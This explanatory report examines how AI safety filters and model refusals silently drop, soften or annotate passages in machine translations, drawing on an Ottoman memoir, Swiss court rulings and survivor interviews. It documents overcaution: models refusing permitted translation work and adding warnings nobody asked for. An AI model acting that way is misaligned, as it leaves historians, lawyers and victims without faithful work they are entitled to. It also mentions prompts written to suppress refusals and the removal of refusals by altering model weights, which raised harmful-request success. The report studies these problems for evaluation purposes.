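# When AI safety filters drop passages from translations: a comparison with translation censorship

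## How safety filters remove text from machine translations

Much machine translation now runs on large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Developers train these models to decline some requests, and many providers add a safety filter, a separate classifier that scores text for harm and can block a request or a reply. These measures are meant to stop a model from producing threats or bomb instructions, but they can also affect a text that somebody only wants to read in another language, such as a war memoir, a victim's statement to the police or a crime novel. The translation then comes back with a passage missing, sometimes with no sign of the gap. Censors and cautious publishers cut translated books in a similar way long before computers.

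Yao (2026) reported in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* that Google translates about a trillion words a month and has more than a billion users. The company began with statistical methods in 2006, switched to neural networks in 2016 and now also uses its Gemini language models. Yao did not say how many of the trillion words each type of model translates, and the type matters a good deal here.

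### Dedicated translators and general language models

A dedicated translation system, usually a neural machine translation (NMT) system, is trained on sentences paired with their translations and only translates. It tries to translate any text it receives, so a threat in Spanish becomes a threat in English, though the wording may be poor. A general language model follows all kinds of instructions, including requests to translate, and its training includes examples of instructions it should refuse.

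Customers can often choose between neural machine translation (NMT) and a language model within one service. Azure Translator uses NMT by default, but customers can select a language model such as GPT-5.4 instead (Microsoft, 2026). Google also sells both a default NMT model and a translation model built on Gemini.

*Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes translating training data of which about 5 percent was unsafe. Language models often refused to translate the unsafe items, while Google Cloud's traditional translator typically did not. The researchers therefore ran a safety classifier over all the data and sent whatever it flagged to the traditional translator.

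Models learn to refuse through training, and more training can undo this. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta tried to detect abusive posts in 17 languages by first translating them into English. They reported that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, refused to translate some of the abusive posts. After further training on translation examples, it refused less in every language. Annotators checked a sample of the posts that the original model had refused and found that the retrained model had produced a valid translation of each one. The sample was small (up to 5 percent of the flagged posts, with a minimum of ten per dataset), but it suggests that a language model can translate abuse well once it has been trained specifically to translate.

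### Refusals and omissions

Translation is a transformation task, in which the user supplies a text and asks only for its form to be changed. Safety filters also interfere with other transformation tasks, such as summarising and transcribing. Müller (2025) complained on Microsoft's support forum that a filter was blocking transcripts of therapy sessions, which clinicians have a duty to document.

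A refusal is a reply in which the model declines the task, or an empty reply caused by a filter. A refusal is easy to notice when someone pastes a single paragraph into a chatbot. In a longer document, a refused piece becomes an omission, which is called marked if the reader can see where text is missing and silent if not.

Azure Translator mostly keeps profanity by default, but it also has settings that mask or delete swear words. Microsoft illustrates these settings with a rude Spanish remark about a car. "Marked" replaces the swear word with asterisks. "Deleted" removes it, so the English reads "What a car", which a reader could easily take for praise.

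### Where a passage can disappear

Long texts usually reach a model through a translation pipeline, software that splits the source text, sends the pieces to a translation model and joins the translations. A piece can drop out at several points.

A safety filter may block a passage before it reaches the model. On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, classifiers check each prompt first, and a high enough score makes the call fail. The filter therefore judges the source text in its original language. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters specifically on eight languages, including English, German and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in others. The filters have been tested less on Amharic, for example, than on German.

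If the prompt gets through, the model itself may still refuse to translate. Its refusal is ordinary text, so the pipeline treats it like a translation. *CAT-Translate* (2026), an account of building small Japanese-English translation models, gives an example. The team generated training data with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, which occasionally refused texts, often abstracts from the medical database PubMed. To catch the refusals, the team searched the output for repeated words such as "sorry" and "refuse". Many of the matches were proper translations, but the team discarded them anyway to be safe. Discarding good translations does little harm to a training set, but it would leave new gaps in a document meant for a reader.

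Models differ widely in how often they refuse to translate text. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost no paragraphs of Swiss Supreme Court judgments, while a small Llama 3.1 model refused many. Newer commercial models still refuse occasionally. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), a collection of deliberately hard translation problems, has a label for refusals and gives an example from Claude Haiku 4.5. Some users try to prevent this with instructions in the prompt. The prompt for a court assistant in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) requires full reproduction "without refusing, omitting, softening, or adding warnings or disclaimers".

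Models can also refuse to translate or return nothing because they handle a language poorly. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), refusals and blanks occurred almost exclusively with three such languages, all African: Dinka, Nigerian Fulfulde and Kanuri. Claude replied that it lacked reliable knowledge of Dinka, while Gemini returned nothing for many sentences. An empty reply alone doesn't show whether the cause was a safety filter or poor command of the language.

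Even if the model translates a passage, a filter may check the translation before delivery and withhold it. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports an example from an older generation of models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2. The English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated into Polish without trouble, but the request for Czech triggered a content filter. The source sentence was the same, so something about the Czech request or the Czech output made the difference. When a service streams its output, sending text as the model writes it, the user may receive the start of a paragraph before the filter stops the rest.

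Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes built-in protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, that developers cannot switch off. In *Completely absurd "Prohibited Content" blocks on literal fiction translations*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user translating a published Chinese fantasy novel into Ukrainian reported 20 such blocks in a row. The chapter describes a fire spirit that changes between a childlike and an adult form, and the user insisted that the chapter had no sexual content. In *Wrongfully blocked and flagged text as PROHIBITED_CONTENT and BLOCKLIST*, another developer had turned off blocking in every adjustable category but still could not get a translation of a text that began with "Lesson Plan". These user complaints cannot establish how often the fixed rules block harmless text, but they show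 that turning off the adjustable filters does not guarantee a complete translation.

The last place text can be lost is the pipeline's own code. In *Gemini API Empty Response Bug Report*, a programmer describes a script that extracted data from 50 scanned German company directories of the 1930s. The script added each piece of the reply to the result only if it contained text ("if chunk.text"). Five files came back empty, and the program finished without an error. The programmer later suspected a length limit rather than a safety block, but the script handles empty replies the same way whatever the cause. One empty sentence in a translated book would be harder to notice than five empty files out of 50.

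Code can also count failed translations. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) accounts for all 16 failures among 17,495 attempts to translate African American English into standard English. The safety filter blocked ten, the translator added commentary to five, and one came back empty.

### How a filter decides

Gemini's adjustable filters are a good example because Google publishes how they work. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that the filters for Gemini on Google Cloud give each text two scores between 0 and 1 in each of four categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. The probability score estimates how likely the text is to belong to the category, and the severity score estimates how harmful the text would be. The filter converts each score into a level (negligible, low, medium or high), and the developer picks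 a threshold.

Call the two levels *p* and *s* and the threshold *t*. By default the filter blocks a reply if, in any category,

*p* ≥ *t* or *s* ≥ *t*.

Developers can switch to a method that ignores severity (*s*) and uses only probability. One of Google's sample replies scores 0.95 for probability of dangerous content (high) and 0.43 for severity (medium), so even the most permissive active threshold, which blocks only at high, stops it. In the hate speech category, the same reply scores 0.11 for probability (negligible) and 0.28 for severity (low). At the strictest threshold, the hate speech scores alone would block the reply under the default method, but not under the probability-only method.

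The separate Gemini API for developers filters text only by how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates this drawback with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might be rated more likely to be unsafe, although most people would find the second worse.

The definitions of the categories matter as much as the arithmetic. On Google Cloud, "sexually explicit" includes text that refers to sexual acts. A complainant's account of a sexual assault can meet that definition, whatever the reason for translating it.

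### What providers filter today, and how a block looks to software

The Gemini API has five adjustable filter categories, the four above plus "jailbreak", which covers prompts designed to get around the filters. Google now leaves these filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but the model's own training and the fixed protections still apply. A leftover template on the Google Cloud page still labels the medium threshold as the default.

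Microsoft's default is stricter. Azure OpenAI blocks hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm rated medium or higher in both prompts and replies, unless customers change the settings. This affects translators of history because Microsoft defines medium violence to include "Historical references to genocide and the Holocaust without endorsement or glorification". A survivor's memoir therefore reaches the blocking level even though its author condemns the events it describes.

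Each of these services notifies the calling software when it has blocked something, but the signals differ, and some look like success. HTTP, the protocol that carries the messages, uses code 400 for a bad request and 200 for a request that worked.

| Service | What the software receives after a block |
|---|---|
| Gemini API | HTTP 400 with a code such as "safety" or "prohibited_content", and no text |
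| Gemini on Google Cloud | For a blocked reply, the finish reason "SAFETY" and an empty text field |
| Azure OpenAI | For a blocked prompt, HTTP 400. For a blocked reply, HTTP 200 with the finish reason "content_filter" and no text or partial text |
| Claude API | For a classifier block, HTTP 200 with the stop reason "refusal", the policy category and possibly some partial text |

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* warns developers that filtered content may be incomplete and advises them to check the finish reason. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring that counts only errors will miss refusals, and that a refused request in a batch job counts as "succeeded". Neither company's signals help when the model declines in its own words, because that refusal arrives as a standard text reply.

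### A five-sentence example

Suppose an aid organisation has a witness statement in Spanish and a script that translates it sentence by sentence. A full English version of this invented statement would read:

1. The soldiers came to our farm just after sunrise.
2. My brother went out to the gate to talk to them.
3. The officer beat him with an iron bar until he was dead.
4. They loaded our flour onto their truck and drove away.
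5. That evening I walked to town to report what I had seen.

The model translates all five. An output filter rates the third sentence above the violence threshold and withholds it, so that reply arrives with the code 200, a finish reason and no text. The script checks whether the reply contains text, finds none and goes on to the fourth sentence. At the end it joins the pieces and saves this:

> The soldiers came to our farm just after sunrise. My brother went out to the gate to talk to them. They loaded our flour onto their truck and drove away. That evening I walked to town to report what I had seen.

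A lawyer reading the file sees a complaint about stolen flour. Each remaining sentence is translated accurately, but "what I had seen" now refers to the theft. If the filter had blocked the prompt instead of the reply, it would have raised an error. But programmers often set long jobs to skip errors and continue, and in that case the saved text would be the same.

The omission is hard to notice because the sentences on either side of it happen to fit together, whereas a mistranslation may leave an odd word or a claim that clashes with the next line. Tekgürler (2025), who tested Gemini on an Ottoman prisoner's memoir in *LLMs for Translation*, also notes that mistakes stand out, while code that moves on to the next sentence can hide a refusal. The lawyer could find the missing killing by comparing the file with the Spanish, but a person who can read the Spanish seldom needs the translation.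 With one more instruction, the script would have marked the omission by writing "[sentence not translated]" whenever a reply came back empty.

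## An Ottoman prisoner's memoir: when reporting violence is flagged as harm

The statement about the farm is fiction, but Tekgürler measured the same kind of loss in a real text, the memoir of Osman Agha of Timișoara. Osman, an Ottoman subject, spent 11 years as a prisoner of war in Austria during the Great Turkish War (1683–1699). His memoir describes battles, beatings, sexual affairs and an escape across Austria in disguise. He finished it in May 1724, and the only surviving copy is in the British Library.

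An old text suited the test because using the statements of living victims raises problems of privacy and consent. Historians also already use language models for first drafts of translations from Ottoman Turkish, for which few other tools exist. Ottoman Turkish was written in an Arabic-based script and borrowed heavily from Arabic and Persian, and Turkish speakers today cannot readily follow it even in Latin letters. Tekgürler knew of no dedicated system for translating it into English. A dedicated translator for modern Turkish scored 2.83 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how closely the wording matches a human translation, and 3.87 after extra training. Gemini 1.5 scored 9.28, and other general language models such as GPT-4o (8.74) and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (9.74) did about as well. All these scores are low, but a historian who used the modern Turkish translator for a passage that a language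 model withheld would get a much worse translation.

### How much stayed untranslated

The Ottoman text came from a 2020 transcription into Latin letters. Alignment software matched it to Giancarlo Casale's 2021 English translation, producing 755 pairs. Some pairs hold several sentences because the two languages divide the story differently. Tekgürler adapted one of Google's code examples, which begins with a translation from French, to send the Ottoman sentences to Gemini 1.5 Pro one at a time and record each reply with its safety scores.

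On the first pass, 208 of the 755 sentences came back untranslated. Language models sometimes fail to translate for no clear reason, so Tekgürler sent those 208 again with the same prompt. Gemini translated 34 of them and left 174 untranslated, or 23 percent of the original 755.

A 1954 German translation went through the same two passes. Gemini left 363 of the 1,699 sentences untranslated after the first pass and, by Tekgürler's count, 328 (19 percent) after the second. One of the 328 came back empty both times without a safety flag, so the analysis covers 327. The counts are off by one, since the second pass reportedly recovered 36 sentences, which would leave 327 even before that exclusion.

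There is a larger discrepancy between the abstract and the body of the paper. According to the abstract, which Tekgürler kept in the workshop version of May 2025, Gemini flagged "between 14% and 23%" of the manuscript. The lowest share in the body is 19 percent, for German, so the results support a range of 19 to 23 percent.

### Which categories triggered the blocks

Tekgürler lists how many sentences the filter blocked for each combination of its four categories. The totals below are sums of those counts. Many sentences crossed the threshold in more than one category, so the "any" columns add up to more than the number of blocked sentences.

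| Category | Ottoman (174 blocked): any | Ottoman: this category alone | German (327 blocked): any | German: this category alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 130 | 46 | 184 | 69 |
| Hate speech | 58 | 0 | 74 | 7 |
| Sexually explicit | 50 | 36 | 138 | 110 |
| Dangerous content | 41 | 6 | 79 | 19 |

Harassment was a factor in three quarters of the Ottoman blocks, which is perhaps unsurprising in a book about captivity, where people constantly threaten and beat one another. Every Ottoman block flagged for hate speech was also flagged for harassment. Osman uses period terms such as "infidel", but he does not call for hatred of any group.

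The reasons for the blocks varied with the plot. Sentences flagged for hate speech, dangerous content and harassment together were most common near the beginning, where soldiers capture Osman, and near the end, where he flees. Flags for sexually explicit content fell mainly in the part where he grows close to a widowed Austrian noblewoman. Flags for harassment, alone or with hate speech, appeared throughout the book. A historian relying on the English output would therefore have missed more of some episodes than others.

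### What the German version shows

Tekgürler ran the German text through Gemini to test whether sentences were being dropped because of the story's content or because Gemini handled an obscure language badly. German training data is plentiful, but Gemini still left about a fifth of the German sentences untranslated, and every sentence in the final analysis carried a safety flag. This is good evidence that the memoir's content was enough to cause blocking on this scale.

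The comparison cannot show that the language made no difference. The German text is divided into more than twice as many pieces, and a long piece has more chances to contain something that triggers the filter, so 23 and 19 percent are not rates for equal amounts of text. The comparison also uses totals, so it is unclear whether the filter blocked the same passages in both languages. The two distributions share a pattern, and Tekgürler describes them as broadly similar, but sexually explicit flags appear in 42 percent of the German blocks and only 29 percent of the Ottoman ones. A peaceful Ottoman text, such as a cookbook or a land register, would have been a useful second control. If Gemini had blocked much of that too, the language would have been a more likely cause.

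### Four passages

One sentence triggered all four categories. Osman's captor beats him and has some Croatians take him to a blacksmith's workshop, where he is put in shackles. The sentence is violent, but the filter also gave it a severity score of 0.637 for sexual content, though it contains none. The likely cause is the word *kerhâne*, which meant a place of work in Ottoman Turkish but means only a brothel in modern Turkish. This explanation is Tekgürler's inference, since the filter returns scores without reasons, but it is plausible. With the adjustable filters off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge", so the translation model had picked up on context that the filter missed. An error like this comes from the language rather than the story, and a comparison of totals could not have revealed it.

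Later work suggests that filters often react to vocabulary in this way. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three safety filters over English web sentences that mention people's gender or origin. They compared the results with a list of sexual words that takes no account of context. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two of the filters agreed with the word list at about 0.5 and the third at 0.25. Human annotators would have kept 91.3 percent of the content that the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the usual error rate, because the researchers used only two annotators and picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

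Flagging more text does not necessarily catch more harm. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested five systems in eleven languages. One moderation classifier flagged 39 to 62 percent of the harmless comparison sentences, depending on the language, but still missed 19 to 54 percent of the hateful ones.

In another blocked sentence from the memoir, Osman accuses someone of raping a young woman, who now fears she is pregnant. The filter scored it 0.867 for sexually explicit severity and also flagged it for harassment and dangerous content. Tekgürler objects that sexual assault is not sexually explicit content. Under Google's current definition, however, it can be, so the filter may have applied its category as written. Google would have to change the definition, for instance by separating sexual description from reports of a crime, because a more accurate classifier would not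 solve this problem.

The filter also blocked a sentence in which Osman records a war crime from the victims' side. Austrian officers tried to stop their troops from robbing and killing Muslims, and shot a few of their own men, but the rest carried on. The sentence had low severity scores, 0.282 for harassment and 0.357 for hate speech, while its probability scores were above 0.6. In most blocked sentences both kinds of score were high, but here a high probability was enough for a block.

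Gemini left one passage untranslated even with the adjustable filters off. The passage describes a fifteen-year-old girl in sexual terms, and Tekgürler concluded that it had triggered Gemini's fixed protections. Tekgürler then wrote a Turkish test sentence in which a girl of the same age reports being sexually assaulted. Gemini did not translate that either.

Providers have good reason for a fixed rule against sexual descriptions of children, but the test sentence contains no such description. A girl might say it to a doctor or a police officer who knows no Turkish. A rule triggered by any combination of an age and a sexual subject will block a victim's report along with the material it is meant to stop.

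### Use and mention

In most of these passages, the filter scored a report of harm as if it were harm. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Snow is cold" uses the word "snow", while "'Snow' has four letters" mentions it. Similarly, a person who makes a threat uses threatening words, while a witness who quotes the threat mentions them.

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can distinguish using words from mentioning them. They studied counterspeech, replies that dispute a hateful or false statement and often repeat some of its words. They used 1,826 pairs of statements and replies, in which the longest shared run of words averaged between three and four words. The best model, GPT-4, mistook mention for use in 20 percent of the replies to hate speech and 23 percent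 of the replies to misinformation.

The team then gave the models an ordinary moderation task, labelling texts as hateful or false. GPT-4 wrongly labelled 8.9 percent of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2 percent of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. It made these errors more often on replies where it had also confused use with mention (15.8 percent) than on the others (4.5 percent). Gligorić and colleagues conclude that the confusion carries over into moderation. Some replies may be hard to classify in any task, which could also explain the link, but it held for all three models they tested.

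GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25 percent of the misinformation replies that contained quotation marks, the standard sign of mention, and 9.8 percent of those without. The marks themselves may not have caused the errors, because people tend to quote the worst phrases word for word. With clear instructions, these models could distinguish use from mention fairly well. When the prompt defined the distinction, gave examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, false alarms on replies to hate speech fell from 8.9 percent to under 2 percent, while the share of real hate speech detected fell only from 80 to 78 percent.

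### Is translating a kind of mentioning?

Gligorić and colleagues excluded translation from their study, and Tekgürler calls the question debatable but insists on the resemblance. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) treats translating as one of several things a system can do with a sensitive phrase, along with mentioning, classifying, reporting and enacting it, and argues that the safe response depends on which of these is happening.

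The argument for counting translation as mention starts from the idea that a translator is responsible for the accuracy of the text, while its content remains the author's responsibility. An interpreter who renders a defendant's "I killed him" has not confessed. If the defendant is lying, the interpreter has not lied, and would be at fault only for changing the words. *Translate, then Detect* offers an especially clear case because its sole purpose in translating abusive posts was to detect them, and the model still declined to translate some.

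Translation lacks the outward signs that someone else's words are being reported. A newspaper puts a threat in quotation marks and names the speaker, whereas a translated memoir simply says "I", which the reader understands to mean Osman. Translating sentence by sentence removes more context, since each request contains one line of the story with no hint that its author died centuries ago. Tekgürler did not test whether longer passages or a note about the source would have reduced the blocking.

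The serious objection is that translated instructions work as well as the original. Someone can translate a recipe for explosives without asserting or endorsing anything, but the translation can still do harm because it lets new readers follow the recipe.

The objection is right about recipes, but it applies equally to cases where everyone agrees that words are being mentioned rather than used. A recipe works just as well in quotation marks under a heading that condemns it. Mentioning words removes whatever depends on a speaker meaning them, so a witness who repeats a threat, an insult or a confession is not threatening, insulting or confessing. Information does not depend on a speaker in this way, and is as useful to a reader in a quotation or translation as in the original.

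Translating can therefore count as mentioning, but some translations are still harmful. When a text's harm comes from someone meaning it, the fact that the model is only translating is a strong reason to let it through. That fact is nearly irrelevant when the harm comes from what readers can do with the text, so a filter has to look at the content itself. The girl's report of an assault belongs with the testimony, but sexual descriptions of children belong with the recipes, because a translation reproduces the description no matter who wrote it first.

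Very little of Osman's memoir seems to give instructions for causing harm. Of the four categories, dangerous content is the one meant to cover such instructions. It applies to 41 of the 174 Ottoman blocks and is the only category for six of them. The 41 include the rape accusation and the trip to the blacksmith, neither of which teaches the reader how to do harm. Tekgürler did not publish all 41, so a few might be harder cases, but concern about instructions cannot justify most of what Gemini withheld.

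A harder problem arises when the person asking for a translation may intend to use the words. A man can write a threat to his former wife and ask a model to translate it into her language. She can paste the same threat into the same model to find out what it says. The text and the request are identical, and the model only translates in both cases, but only he intends to use the threat. Gligorić and colleagues make a related point about counterspeech, where speakers can use mentioning to hide what they really intend. No filter can distinguish these requests by the text alone, so any duty to refuse would have to rest on other evidence about the user. This doubt about intent hardly arises with a memoir finished in 1724.

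### Other archives and other testimony

The filter withheld 23 percent of the sentences, but this figure comes from one manuscript and an old model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose successors come with the adjustable filters off by default. Tekgürler discusses only four of the blocked passages closely, and nobody has counted how many of the blocks a careful reader would call mistakes.

The figure is far above the rate for ordinary text. *MultiSlav* reports that safety filters blocked 0.55 percent of GPT-3.5's translations and 0.12 percent of PaLM-2's on a standard set of test sentences. The researchers checked all the blocked sentences by hand and found subjects such as manslaughter, drugs and explosives. The models and filters differ from Tekgürler's, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that a test on everyday sentences is a poor guide to how often filters will block passages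 of a war memoir.

Encyclopedia articles fall in between. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. Repeating a text is an even purer case of mention than translating it, because the words stay the same. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent across the systems. GPT-5 declined to repeat the article on capital punishment in Indonesia, citing graphic descriptions of violence, but repeated those on capital punishment in general and in the United States. Not every refusal concerned safety. In its first run, GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 103 of its 166 refusals.

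The size of each request also affects how much text is lost when a filter blocks it. Tekgürler's method lost one sentence at a time. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) built a question game from encyclopedia summaries and sent up to 1,024 of them in a single prompt. Two of the six providers, both hosted in China, rejected the largest prompts as unsafe or high-risk. One unacceptable paragraph was enough to block a request of 126,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and the error message did not identify the paragraph. An archivist would at least notice a failure of that size. One of the filters was also inconsistent, blocking a prompt ten times in a row after letting it through twice, so a second attempt may succeed only by chance.

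The closest newer parallel to the memoir is *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026), a study of interviews with 21 Black men in the Washington area who had survived shootings and other community violence. The team asked two small Llama models to list the themes in each excerpt, a job researchers normally do by hand. On average across the experiments, the models refused 44 percent of the requests, leaving up to 65 percent of some men's accounts unanalysed.

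The most common reason given in the refusals was that the descriptions of violence were too graphic, although many of the prompts presented the request as research with survivors. In some replies, the models declined to discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence". A racial slur that the men used without hostility almost guaranteed a refusal. Human researchers were able to code all of the same interviews.

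Zhu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the share of requests refused and their measures of quality. A run that skipped much of the testimony could score as well as one that skipped little, because the themes it found in the remaining text still matched the human list.

Listing themes is a different task from translating, and the Llama models are known for caution. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models in the interview study, also often refused the Swiss court paragraphs in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. Its refusal rate rose from 19 to 40 percent when the prompt mentioned the supreme court, while Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing either way. Violent testimony therefore does not inevitably lead to refusals. The choice of model can matter more than the text, and explaining the setting can increase refusals, even though it ought to make clear that the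 text is only reporting violence.

Models may also be refusing less and interfering in other ways. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026), researchers asked models about books that people have tried to restrict. The models mostly answered, but how much they warned and hedged depended on the type of book and how the question was framed. A translator that behaved this way would omit fewer passages, but readers would have to watch for warnings and hedges that the author never wrote.

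## Refusing, omitting, softening and commenting: how often each occurs

Safety training and filters can make a translation unfaithful in four ways. The table shows what each would do to one sentence of the invented witness statement, "The officer beat him with an iron bar until he was dead."

| Departure | Definition | What the lawyer might read |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to translate, or a filter returns an empty reply | "I can't help with descriptions of graphic violence." |
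| Omission | The passage is missing from a translation that otherwise continues | The brother walks to the gate, and then the soldiers load the flour |
| Softening | The translation keeps the passage but weakens its explicit, violent or offensive content | "The officer assaulted him, and he died." |
| Added comment | The translation contains a warning, judgement or correction that is not in the source text | The full sentence, then "Note: this passage describes disturbing violence." |

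One reply can combine several of these behaviors, such as by softening a passage and adding a warning. A model can also omit something without refusing, by skipping one line of a paragraph it translates.

Many studies report only a refusal rate, the share of requests that a model refused. Suppose a model translates 100 paragraphs, omits a sentence from five of them, softens ten others and attaches warnings to another twenty. Its refusal rate is zero, although 35 of the paragraphs are unfaithful.

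### The Swiss court benchmark

The most detailed figures for translation come from criminal rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Clerks and magistrates there use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations between official languages they already know well. The rulings describe violent and sexual offences in detail, and the models often refuse or add warnings. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, by Wuhrmann and colleagues, reports how often this happens.

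The team started with more than 15,000 public documents from the court's criminal division and kept long paragraphs with at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms. That left 648 extracts. They used three language models to compare these in pairs for severity and kept the 100 most severe. Of these, 89 percent concern sexual offences or minors and 11 percent physical violence. The team avoided selecting texts by whether models refused them, because the results would then have depended on which models were used for the selection.

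The team wanted each of the 100 original extracts (71 in German, 29 in French) in German, French, Italian and English. Most mainstream models refused to translate some of them, so the team used Grok 4.3, which has weaker safeguards. The models under test then translated each of the resulting 400 texts into the other three languages, once with the instruction in the source language and once with it in the target language. This took 2,400 prompts (400 × 3 × 2). Another 2,800 prompts were for summaries, for a total of 5,200.

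Wuhrmann and colleagues ran every prompt three times on five open models. Three other language models judged each reply, and the majority decided whether it contained a refusal or a warning. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Refused to translate | Added a warning when translating | Refused to summarise | Added a warning when summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
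| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2 | 26.5 | 0.0 | 8.2 |

Gemma 4 refused almost as rarely as Qwen3, but it attached a warning to more than a quarter of its translations, while Qwen3 attached none. GPT-OSS refused 7 percent of the translations and never added a warning. Wuhrmann and colleagues write that the models prone to warnings add them far more often when translating than when summarising. This is true of Llama and Gemma, but Apertus warned slightly more often in summaries.

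A clerk can delete a warning, but only after reading a judgement of the events before the account of them. One of Gemma's summaries opens with "This passage describes a horrific act of sexual abuse". The German source uses a verb form that presents the account as reported, so the court is not asserting at that point that the events happened.

### What the judges could not score

The three judges agreed almost perfectly on refusals in translation, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.98 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed fairly well on warnings, at 0.80. Their agreement on softening was barely above chance, at 0.05, so the team dropped softening from the results.

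The judges' definition of softening also covered explicit details the model left out. The benchmark therefore has no usable figures for omission or softening, two of the four departures. The judges rarely reported either one in translations, but they disagreed about where each occurred, so the lack of a report is poor evidence that a translation was complete.

The warning rates may also be too low. The judges saw only the first 1,500 characters of each reply, and every original extract was longer than 1,000. They would have missed a warning at the end of a long translation. The team did not check the judges' decisions against those of human experts.

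These rates apply to the most severe texts the team could find, and Wuhrmann and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates for a court's routine work. The great majority of the 15,000 documents contain nothing that would trigger a safety measure. Even among the 648 extracts, refusals and warnings in summaries were rare outside the 100 most severe.

### Output language, instruction language and chance

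The language of the translation made a large difference. The next table gives the percentages for the models that refused or added warnings often enough to compare.

| Translating into | Llama refused | GPT-OSS refused | Llama warned | Apertus warned | Gemma warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.9 | 6.6 | 11.7 | 3.9 | 21.4 |
| French | 13.6 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 23.4 |
| Italian | 4.6 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 20.2 |
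| English | 5.4 | 4.4 | 12.8 | 20.4 | 41.2 |

Llama refused about seven times as often when translating the same rulings into French as into German. No language was the worst for every model. GPT-OSS refused most often when translating into Italian, but all three models that added warnings added the fewest to Italian translations. The team attributes these differences to developers applying safety training unevenly across languages, which makes each model sensitive in different places. The source language had less effect on Llama's refusal rate, which ranged from 4.6 percent for Italian sources to 8.8 percent for German ones.

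A weakness of these comparisons is that only one version of each extract is the court's own text, and Grok's translations may be milder or harsher than the original.

The effect of the instruction's language is more certain, because the source text and target language stay the same in this comparison. When the instruction was in the source language instead of the target language, the odds of a refusal were 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS. If a model refused 5 percent of requests with the instruction in the target language, switching to the source language would raise that to about 8 percent at Llama's ratio and 12 percent at GPT-OSS's. A clerk using either model to translate a German ruling into French would therefore likely get fewer refusals by writing the instruction in French.

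Identical requests can also get different replies, because models generate text partly at random. Across all five models and both tasks, 81.1 percent of prompts led to no refusal or warning in any of the three runs. Another 8.2 percent led to a refusal or warning in one run, 4.7 percent in two and 6.0 percent in all three.

From these figures, Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute 27 percent of the variation to chance and the rest to stable differences between prompts and models. The true share due to chance is probably higher, because three runs are too few to reveal all the randomness. A prompt that fails one time in five will pass all three runs about half the time and so look perfectly stable. Applying the standard correction for a small number of runs to the published figures raises the share due to chance to about 41 percent.

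Based on the same figures, a second attempt at a prompt that had produced a refusal or warning would produce another about 64 percent of the time. Retrying is therefore worthwhile but unreliable, much as it was with the Ottoman memoir.

### Naming the court in the prompt

The team also tried to reduce refusals with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before each request. It tested Llama on 500 prompts, half of which had previously led to a refusal or a warning. A one-sentence system prompt identifying the model as an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court halved the refusal rate and reduced warnings. A much longer version, which explicitly permitted disturbing material, mainly suppressed warnings and had only a moderate effect on refusals.

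The team ran each version once and calls for a larger test. Some of the improvement may be luck unless the team also re-ran the prompts without a system prompt, since prompts chosen because they failed will often succeed on a second run. This effect would not explain why the short version prevented more refusals than the long one.

In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, a later study that shares an author with the benchmark, mentioning a supreme court instead increased refusals, by amounts that varied greatly by language. Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8 percent of English paragraphs without the mention and 69.0 percent with it, but its refusal rate in German rose only from 25.6 to 28.5 percent. For a small version of Apertus, the rate rose from 1.1 to 19.3 percent in French and by less than 3 points in English and German.

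Several differences could explain the conflict. The later study used much smaller models and asked them to extract key information instead of translating. Its prompt also described the user ("I am legal counsel"), whereas the benchmark's system prompt described the model. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so a court would have to test its own wording on its own model.

Developers can also change a model's weights to remove refusals, but after Wuhrmann and colleagues did this to Llama, the success rate of harmful requests in a standard test rose from 14.5 to 55.5 percent.

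### Softening without refusing

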